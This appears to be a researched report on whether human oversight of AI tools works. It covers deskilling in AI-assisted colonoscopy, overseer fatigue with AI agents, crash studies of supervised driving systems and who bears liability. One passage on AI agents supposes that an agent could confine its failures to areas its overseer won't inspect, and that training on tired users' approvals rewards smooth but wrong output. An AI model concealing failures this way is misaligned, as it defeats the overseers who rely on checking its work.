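These experiments all measured people while they had the tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined what happened when the tool was off. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. As part of a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors did some colonoscopies without it.

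The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the software caused the fall, the baseline for judging such tools changes. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, about 3 percentage points above their unassisted rate in the same months but about 3 points below their rate before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already grown used to it.

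But the fall could have other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the clinics introduced the software to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

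Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in detection rates after adjusting for patients' age and sex. They couldn't adjust for haste because they had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the instrument. Rates fell most at the clinics where they were initially highest, which may partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths that matter most) found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

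Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can count on the software to spot polyps may focus on other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if the clinic fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is absent or wrong. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they had AI. They infer that doctors wait for the software's markers instead of searching systematically. Such a habit could form within weeks and might be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill.

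In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, whose search ran to August 2026, found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI. Skill loss is therefore the least well established of the mechanisms in medicine, though it may be the most damaging in the long run.

### Whether overseeing agents wears out the overseer

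Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent produces plans, actions and results faster than its user can read them, so the user takes shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they rely on these shortcuts, they become less familiar with the code and get less practice in the reasoning needed to spot a bad plan.

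Companies often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve any summary that reads smoothly, training on their approvals will reward smooth summaries, and later users will find errors even harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those areas.

The evidence for this chain is uneven. The shortcuts are documented among programmers, but much of the evidence for lasting decline comes from users' own reports or from other activities. One experiment found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak evidence about whether a programmer will miss a faulty plan after a year of using agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility.

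A person who gets used to a tool that is usually right may learn to check it less, so adapting to AI agents could make their effects worse. Some people expect these effects to be modest and to fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent acts on the user's authority as the user tries to follow along. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt.

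Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with others who think better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem, but note that reading an explanation takes the same attention that reviewers are running short of. An explanation can also be wrong, or pull the reviewer toward the tool's answer. And a better interface can't fully make up for fatigue after hours of approvals.

The remaining objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. Defenders of oversight reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI, that regulations require oversight now, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. This reply counters the claim that agents will become perfect, but an imperfect agent could still do better without a reviewer than with one.

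### Failure by default

None of this shows that oversight must fail. Mitchell and colleagues criticize current designs and propose remedies, such as planting known errors to test whether the overseer catches them. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency where tasks competed for attention, and an employer can partly control that competition. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support missed no more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it.

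A newer trial suggests that information about an AI's accuracy can help doctors do better even when some of its advice is wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, based on the average of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But because the ratings also depend on language models, a wrong recommendation may still be rated green if those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

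Because people can become complacent, a tool isn't safe merely because someone is responsible for checking it. That doesn't by itself justify waiting, since imperfect checking can still leave people better off than no tool, as it did in the simulated consultations. But someone has to measure what share of the tool's errors people catch under ordinary working conditions, after the novelty has worn off, and measure it again whenever the tool improves substantially.

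## What supervised driving has shown

In the autumn of 2012, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the team for the motorway part of their commute. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. The drivers joined the motorway by hand, settled into a lane and switched on the self-driving software. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention, and they knew that cameras were filming them.

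The drivers found their commutes less tiring, and one said she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But another turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop because he wanted to charge his phone. Krafcik later recalled in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* that others texted, put on make-up or fell asleep. Google stopped the trial after a few weeks because a driver had fallen asleep. In 2013 the company gave up on driver assistance and committed to cars that need no driver.

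Neither account gives the number of volunteers or compares how often they looked away while supervising the car and while driving by hand. Waymo also has a commercial reason to tell the story, since it justifies the company's strategy. Even so, these drivers had more reasons to pay attention than most car owners have. They had promised their employer in writing that they would, and they could lose the car if they broke that promise. Jalopnik concludes that there is no way around the problem, but the trial doesn't establish that. Neither account mentions an alarm for drivers who looked away, a feature many later systems have.

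Drivers need time to take over even after an alarm. Waymo cites research by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which drivers took five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In a 2015 NHTSA study, some participants took as long as 17 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 to 230 metres in five to eight seconds and about 490 metres in 17. A warning 100 metres before an obstacle would come too late for any of these drivers. A driver using a Level 2 system may get no warning, and then the delay begins only when she notices the problem.

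### Braking in an emergency and steering all the time

Google's trial was too small to show whether assisted cars crash more or less often than others. Carmakers have since sold millions of assisted cars, so researchers can now use crash records to compare features that work in different ways. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is imminent, while a Level 2 system steers and controls speed continuously.

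The largest study of these features is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership in which eleven carmakers, not including Tesla, pool data with the US government. The study matched the equipment lists of 98 million cars to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of those cars had been in crashes between 2016 and 2023.

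PARTS didn't know how far each car had driven, so it used the number of times cars were hit from behind to estimate how much they were out in traffic. Emergency braking should make a car less likely to hit the vehicle ahead, but it does little to stop other drivers from hitting that car from behind. If cars without the feature hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times per 100, the feature has cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%. Newer cars crash less often for many other reasons, so PARTS also adjusted for model year, along with the driver's age, alcohol, weather and other factors.

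| Feature | Type of crash | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, crashes with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Lane-departure warning and lane keeping | Single car leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| The same two features plus lane centring | Single car leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Lane keeping steers the car back when it starts to drift out of its lane, while lane centring steers continuously. Lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, makes a Level 2 system. Adding lane centring lowered the reduction in all crashes by about one percentage point and raised the reduction in injury crashes by about the same amount. Emergency braking reduced crashes by 45.5% in cars from 2015–2017 and by 51.6% in cars from 2021–2023, so carmakers improved it while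 it was in public use, without asking drivers to supervise it.

### Whether Level 2 systems prevent crashes

Studies of particular Level 2 systems have also found no clear benefit beyond that of the emergency features. IIHS (2024) summarises two of them, one by the insurers' institute itself and one by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Both covered Nissan Rogues from 2017–2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013–2017.

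HLDI found from insurance claims that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMW's system brought no significant further reduction either. But claims don't record the type of road, and most come from minor collisions at low speed, where drivers seldom use Level 2 systems. A benefit on motorways could easily go undetected in this data.

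Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, looked for that hidden benefit. She used police reports from 17 states and counted only rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures, which a Level 2 system might prevent. She compared cars with the Level 2 system to cars with only the matching emergency features. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Cars and type of crash | Difference on motorways | Difference on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
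|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% fewer (45% fewer to no difference) | 43% fewer (59% to 20% fewer) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 25% fewer (44% fewer to no difference) | 31% fewer (49% to 7% fewer) |
| BMW, lane departure | 11% fewer (32% fewer to 17% more) | No significant difference |

Other differences in the cars or their owners probably explain at least part of the good motorway results for Nissans with ProPILOT Assist, because these cars also crashed less on slow roads. Drivers rarely switch such systems on there, and below 37 mph Nissan's lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Better headlights may be one reason. The gap in lane departures was widest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which by themselves cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%.

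Road type could also have distorted the comparison. Cicchino knew how far the cars had driven in total, but not how far on each type of road. If people who buy ProPILOT Assist do most of their driving on motorways, they will have few crashes on slow roads because they seldom drive there. The same flaw would hide part of any real benefit on motorways. The result for slow roads is therefore a good reason to doubt the apparent benefit, but doesn't disprove it.

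The BMWs show how easily one feature's effect can be mistaken for another's. Those with adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, while those with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer. Cicchino then found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better version of emergency braking. On some models, the basic version worked only up to 35 mph, while the better one worked at any speed. She therefore left BMW's rear-end crashes out of her analysis.

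Neither study could determine whether the system was on when a car crashed. In a field test that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers used their Level 2 system on only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If a system is on for 20% of motorway miles and halves the crash rate while it is on, the overall rate falls by only 10%. If it is on for 10% of miles and doubles the crash rate during them, the overall rate rises by 10%. The BMW result is consistent with either change, and with no effect. IIHS's president, David Harkey, compares partial automation to power windows and heated seats. He is right that nobody has shown it to be a safety feature, but the data don't show that it is harmless either.

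The cars were also between five and eleven years old when IIHS published its summary, and newer systems may work better. PARTS included cars up to model year 2023 and still found little gain from lane centring, although it counted crashes on all roads. Cicchino cites two studies of Super Cruise, General Motors' Level 2 system. One found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways between cars with and without it. The other found that hard braking was less common while the system was on. Tesla's own figures are far more favourable, but they have the comparison problems discussed earlier.

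Even an excellent Level 2 system that works only on motorways could prevent few crashes. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the US were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstate motorways. If drivers used the system for half of their miles there, it could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents many of those. A system such as Tesla's, which also works in cities, could prevent more, but the driver has to supervise it in much more complicated traffic.

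### Attention after a month of use

Crash records don't show what drivers are doing behind the wheel, so IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed them. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) followed ten volunteers as they got used to a Volvo with a Level 2 system. After a month, they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures reflect corrections IIHS made after finding errors in how it had coded the video.

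Ten drivers of one model are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but its direction matches what research on complacency predicts. It means that a person's behavior on a test drive or in the first week of ownership is a poor guide to how they will supervise the car later. In observational studies, IIHS (2023) also found that people using Level 2 systems tend to drive faster and look away from the road more often and for longer.

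### The BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's report on Ford's BlueCruise covers two fatal crashes in early 2024. It is unusually detailed because the cars recorded where their drivers were looking. In each crash, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car on a motorway at night, and neither the driver nor the software braked or steered away.

On 24 February, a Honda was stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. A driver ahead of a Ford saw it in time and moved quickly into the next lane, but the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

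Ford's driver monitoring system alerts drivers who look away from the road for five continuous seconds. It alerted this driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. But a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count, so a driver could watch the road only about 4% of the time and never trigger an alert. In the last five seconds before the crash, the system gave no warning and rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

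The software was also weak at the task the driver was responsible for. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow down for vehicles that have been stationary since its sensors first detected them. Ford chose this limitation because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. Hands-free mode nevertheless works up to 80 mph, and the owner's manual doesn't specifically mention the limitation. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the current generation of its separate emergency braking system to react to a stationary car in such conditions either.

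The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved round them, lost control and hit a barrier. The Ford then struck the Hyundai at 72 mph and pushed it into the Toyota. Both men died. One had been standing in the road, and the other was getting out of his car.

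In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's driver was impaired. A hospital test about three and a half hours later measured her alcohol level at 0.126 grams per decilitre, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and another test found cannabis. In San Antonio, the police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver. The man in the Honda was drunk, with an alcohol level about four times the Texas standard, which may be why he had stopped in a traffic lane.

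Speed mattered most in Philadelphia, where roadworks had lowered the limit to 45 mph. The Ford could adapt its speed to the limit, but the driver could use BlueCruise without switching that feature on, and even with it on, she could have set the car to exceed the limit by 20 mph. The NTSB judged that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn her sooner or soften the impact. Driver monitoring also failed, though not in the same way as in San Antonio. It recorded that she was looking through the windscreen, but the NTSB thinks she was probably using her phone, and the system could not distinguish a phone in her line of sight from the road behind it.

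The NTSB found that both drivers had enough opportunity to see and avoid the stopped cars, and it attributed their failure partly to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and the US government for setting no standards for driver monitoring. It wants Ford's system to add up short distractions over a longer period, which would have been more likely to detect the San Antonio driver's inattention.

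Two crashes are too few to show how often supervision fails. The drunk driver in Philadelphia was doing 72 mph in roadworks and might have crashed without BlueCruise, so that crash is weak evidence against supervised driving in general. The San Antonio crash is more troubling because the driver was apparently sober and had a clean driving record, and the monitoring system worked as Ford had designed it.

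No one knows how many similar crashes there have been. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the investigators. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database of crashes involving Level 2 systems probably doesn't include all of them.

### The investigations of Tesla

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD fails to notice when glare, fog or dust has blinded its cameras, or warns the driver too late. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes involving this possible defect, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software alerted the driver to the camera problem immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla has since updated the software, but its analysis suggests that the update might have made a difference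 in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that Tesla reported too few cases because of gaps in its data.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3.2 million cars. At this stage, the agency decides whether to seek a recall. On 2 July it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, which requires Tesla to report data including the miles driven each month since July 2024 with FSD, with Autopilot and by hand. With these figures, NHTSA could begin to calculate crash rates. The letter also raises the possibility that the drivers didn't know the software could no longer see properly, or didn't know that they were responsible for intervening.

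The other investigation, PE25012, concerns traffic violations and is at an earlier stage, a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 for about 2.9 million cars (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Reuters reported that the agency was then reviewing 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had driven into a junction against a red light. The count later rose to 80 alleged violations, according to the website EVMagz, although several of the original ones happened at a single junction in Maryland. NHTSA (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for some answers to 23 February after Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand.

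An attentive driver has a fair chance of stopping the software from running a red light, because she can see the light too. Errors caused by poor visibility are harder to prevent. Glare that obscures the cameras' view may also dazzle the driver, and nothing on the road shows that the software has stopped detecting the car ahead.

In September 2026, Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* mentioned both investigations without reporting an outcome for either. The article mainly covered a letter from Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The videos suggest that some drivers can defeat or evade Tesla's monitoring, but they don't show how many do.

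People can also blame the software too soon. In June 2026 a Tesla in Texas crashed into a house and killed a grandmother. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the self-driving software was not at fault.

### Waymo's record

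Waymo has much better evidence for the approach it chose after the 2012 trial. Both its own figures and those of IIHS, described earlier, show that its driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's remote staff can advise a car in a confusing situation, but the software does the driving, and the staff are not there to catch an error within a second.

One weakness of these comparisons is that they use the average driver as the baseline. Goodall estimates that the average driver crashes about 1.5 times as often as a sober, attentive one. If that ratio holds in Waymo's cities, the 68% reduction in crashes that IIHS found means Waymo's cars crash about half as often as a sober, attentive driver (0.32 × 1.5 = 0.48). That is still a large advantage, though Goodall's figure comes from other places and includes many minor collisions.

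Waymo's cars are also newer than most of the cars around them. Emergency braking alone roughly halves rear-end crashes, so part of Waymo's lead over human drivers probably comes from comparing modern cars with older ones. But modern safety equipment is unlikely to explain all of the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found.

Waymo still uses human supervision when it starts in a new city, with trained specialists behind the wheel. Unlike car owners, they watch the road as their job, and their employer can limit their shifts and check how well they do it. Trained drivers can still get distracted. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver was looking at her phone.

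### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla reached driverless service by selling supervised software first. On 3 September 2026 it began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. According to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026), Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas at the time, 45 of them Cybercabs. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that by 19 November Tesla was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida, mostly with its ordinary Model Y. It also runs taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a driver still supervises each car because of California's rules.

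Tesla is also selling the Cybercab to selected customers for $29,990, plus $299 a month for the software, according to *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026). On the day the service began, NHTSA opened an audit (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*) into how Tesla had certified that a car without manual controls met federal safety standards.

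Tesla's supporters can point to this service as proof that supervised release works as a stage towards full automation. Tesla's customers drive far more miles with FSD than any company could pay employees to drive, which exposes the software to rare situations. When a driver takes over, the car also records a moment when the software may have been about to make a mistake, and engineers can use that record to improve the next version. Shadow mode can't supply the same information, because the software has to be in control for a driver to correct it.

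This is a plausible account of how Tesla improved its software, but there is little public evidence of how much the takeovers contributed. Takeovers also reveal only the mistakes that drivers notice, so they can miss problems like those behind the crashes in poor visibility. According to NHTSA, Tesla began work on better detection of such conditions on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. If the crash prompted this work, Tesla did learn from the supervised fleet, but only because supervision had failed to prevent the crash.

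Tesla's driverless record is also still too short to show that its approach has produced a safe car. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'* put the fleet's unsupervised driving at about a million miles in September 2026. People driving modern Teslas by hand have about 0.5 to 1 collisions that set off an airbag per million miles on city streets, so an equally safe fleet would probably have had one or none. A fleet twice as dangerous could have the same record by luck.

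### What the record supports about staging

Waymo operated driverless taxis before Tesla did, without first selling the public cars that drivers had to supervise, so selling such cars is not a necessary step. It may still have helped Tesla, which relies on cameras alone and can't copy Waymo's method exactly. Nobody knows how long Tesla would have needed without the miles its customers drove.

The claim that supervised driving makes roads safer in the meantime is harder to defend. Studies of Level 2 systems have found no clear benefit beyond the emergency features, and the studies are too imprecise to rule out harm while the systems are on. People who support supervised release because of what the software may become therefore cannot count lives saved now as an established benefit. For a government that wants fewer crashes soon, the evidence for emergency braking is far stronger, and it protects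 even inattentive drivers.

The record better supports a narrower kind of staged deployment, in which a company starts with trained employees supervising the software in a limited area and removes them once the software performs well enough. Waymo got its results this way. Those results don't prove that the approach would work for a car that people can drive anywhere, and the approach leaves most drivers waiting for years. But it lets the company measure its supervisors' attention and test the software without a driver before millions of people depend on it.

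## Who bears the risk when the tool fails

A company that employs trained supervisors for its test cars carries much of the risk itself. It pays their wages, insures the cars and is responsible for accidents as the supervisors' employer. When it sells supervised software to the public, much of this burden moves to its customers. Critics call this shifting risk onto users, a phrase which covers three burdens. A law or a contract can move one of them without the others.

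The most obvious risk is physical harm, which falls on a driver whose car steers into a barrier. Legal blame is a separate risk, because a driver who is unhurt in a crash that kills someone else can still be prosecuted or sued. Even a driver who never crashes does the unpaid work of checking the software on every trip.

That unpaid work is worth a lot to the maker. Tesla's customers drove 1.9 billion miles with the software in the first ten months of 2025. If they averaged 30 mph, which is only a guess, they spent about 63 million hours supervising it. Hiring people to do this at $20 an hour would have cost nearly $1.3 billion. But most of these customers would have been driving anyway, so the software changed their work more than it added to it. A doctor who has to check an AI tool's drafts on top of her usual appointments has a stronger complaint.

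Bystanders can also suffer physical harm, though they never chose the tool and gain no convenience from it. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes, everyone who died was outside the Ford.

### The objection

The complaint about blame is the most developed of the three, and it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The maker profits from releasing the tool.
2. The overseer is the person named as responsible for its errors.
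3. The overseer cannot in practice prevent those errors from causing harm.
4. So responsibility lands where control is weakest.

A carmaker that profits from each sale but pays for few of the crashes has less reason to prevent them. Profit alone is no objection, since every carmaker profits from selling cars. With Level 2 systems, the maker pays for few crashes almost by definition, because the driver is responsible at all times. Users often bear the consequences outside driving as well, as when judges sanction lawyers for citations that a chatbot invented.

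The third premise is too strong, because drivers catch many errors. Suppose drivers of one car model face 1,000 dangerous software errors a year and catch 95% of them, and the other 50 end in crashes. In most of those crashes, the driver could have braked in time if she had been watching, so a court can reasonably find her at fault. But at the start of the year, the maker could have predicted about 50 crashes, even without knowing who would have them. Better monitoring of drivers might have cut the number to 20.

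In this example, the maker has far more control than any driver over how many crashes happen, but each driver has a good deal of control over her own crash. The conclusion is therefore right about the total number of crashes but often wrong about an individual crash that reaches court. It is right about both when the error leaves even an attentive driver too little time to react.

### The moral crumple zone

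*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) contains the best-known version of the objection. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or on purpose.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they should have lowered it. They had enough time and information to recover. But Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.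 She traces part of the problem to certification, which counts an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Operators are more likely to be blamed when a crash makes the news immediately and they appear to have been in control. She is writing about public blame rather than legal liability, though she expects public blame to influence liability.

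### Testing the idea on the Tempe crash

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could face charges.

Criminal liability also fell on the safety driver rather than on Uber. In March 2019 a county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

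Blame therefore fell on the driver, as Elish would expect, but it is less clear that she had only limited control. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that she had streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Her lawyers said that she was reading work messages and that the show was playing on another phone. Either way, the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

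But Uber had made that crash much more likely. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and it could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. When Uber's software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it was designed to wait a second before braking, which gave the driver time to act. If a crash had become unavoidable by then, the software would not brake hard even to soften the impact.

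Uber had also weakened the human safeguard. About five months earlier, it had cut the employees in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed its drivers, but Uber seldom reviewed the footage. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against phones and dismissed nine of them. Uber had direct evidence that some of its drivers weren't watching the road, but it still relied on one driver as the last safeguard.

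The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the organisation's decisions (quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019). The Tempe case therefore supports a moderate version of Elish's idea. The driver deserved blame, but she, not Uber, was held criminally responsible. Uber did face other consequences, as it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019).

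The case for blaming the overseer is also stronger here than it would be for most car owners. The Tempe driver had at least three weeks of training, including practice with jaywalking pedestrians, and watching the road was her job.

### The Benavides verdict

Civil courts can divide responsibility in a way that Tempe's prosecutors did not. On 25 April 2019 a Tesla owner in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone while driving on Autopilot and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

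In a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the driver had his foot on the accelerator and admitted that he was wrong to be distracted. The plaintiffs still argued that Tesla had sold a defective product. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) describes two of their theories: that Tesla let people switch on Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that its checks on driver attention were too weak. The car had also detected that it was leaving the drivable part of the road, but it neither warned the driver nor braked.

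In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault. The jury awarded $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo and $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, plus $200 million in punitive damages for them to share, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The compensation awards cover only Tesla's 33% share, so the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. Punitive damages make up more than 80% of what Tesla owes. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

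In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed. It also says a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times the compensation (Electrek, 2026). If the cap applies to Tesla's own share, the total falls to about $170 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the appeal and argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026).

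If the verdict stands, it shows that a maker can still be liable when a distracted driver is also at fault. The jury held the driver mostly responsible, but the state fined him only $1,000, and he settled with the victims for an undisclosed amount. In this case at least, most of the known financial cost fell on the company.

One verdict doesn't show that this is the usual result, and two California juries found in Tesla's favour in Autopilot cases in 2023. The Benavides family also waited more than six years for a verdict, and had to use data the car had recorded to prove what the software had done.

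Many victims may never learn that software was involved. In August 2026 a Tesla in New Jersey crossed the central reservation and killed Phillip Eastman, who was driving an SUV the other way. The police said the driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla's report to the federal regulator marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". That doesn't show the software caused the crash, because the regulator's rule covers any system that was active within 30 seconds of the impact. But a family that has read only the police account has no reason to ask whether software was involved.

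### What Tesla told its customers

Drivers can supervise a system properly only if they know it needs supervision. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla replied that it had always told drivers to stay attentive.

In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department confirmed that it would not suspend sales. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict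 Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) includes a related headline that gives the outcome.

The finding concerns what Tesla told people, not whether Autopilot was dangerous or had caused any particular crash. But a maker can't rely on its customers' consent to a risk if its advertising misled them about it. The remedy did not help people who had already bought their cars under the old name.

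### When the driver is to blame

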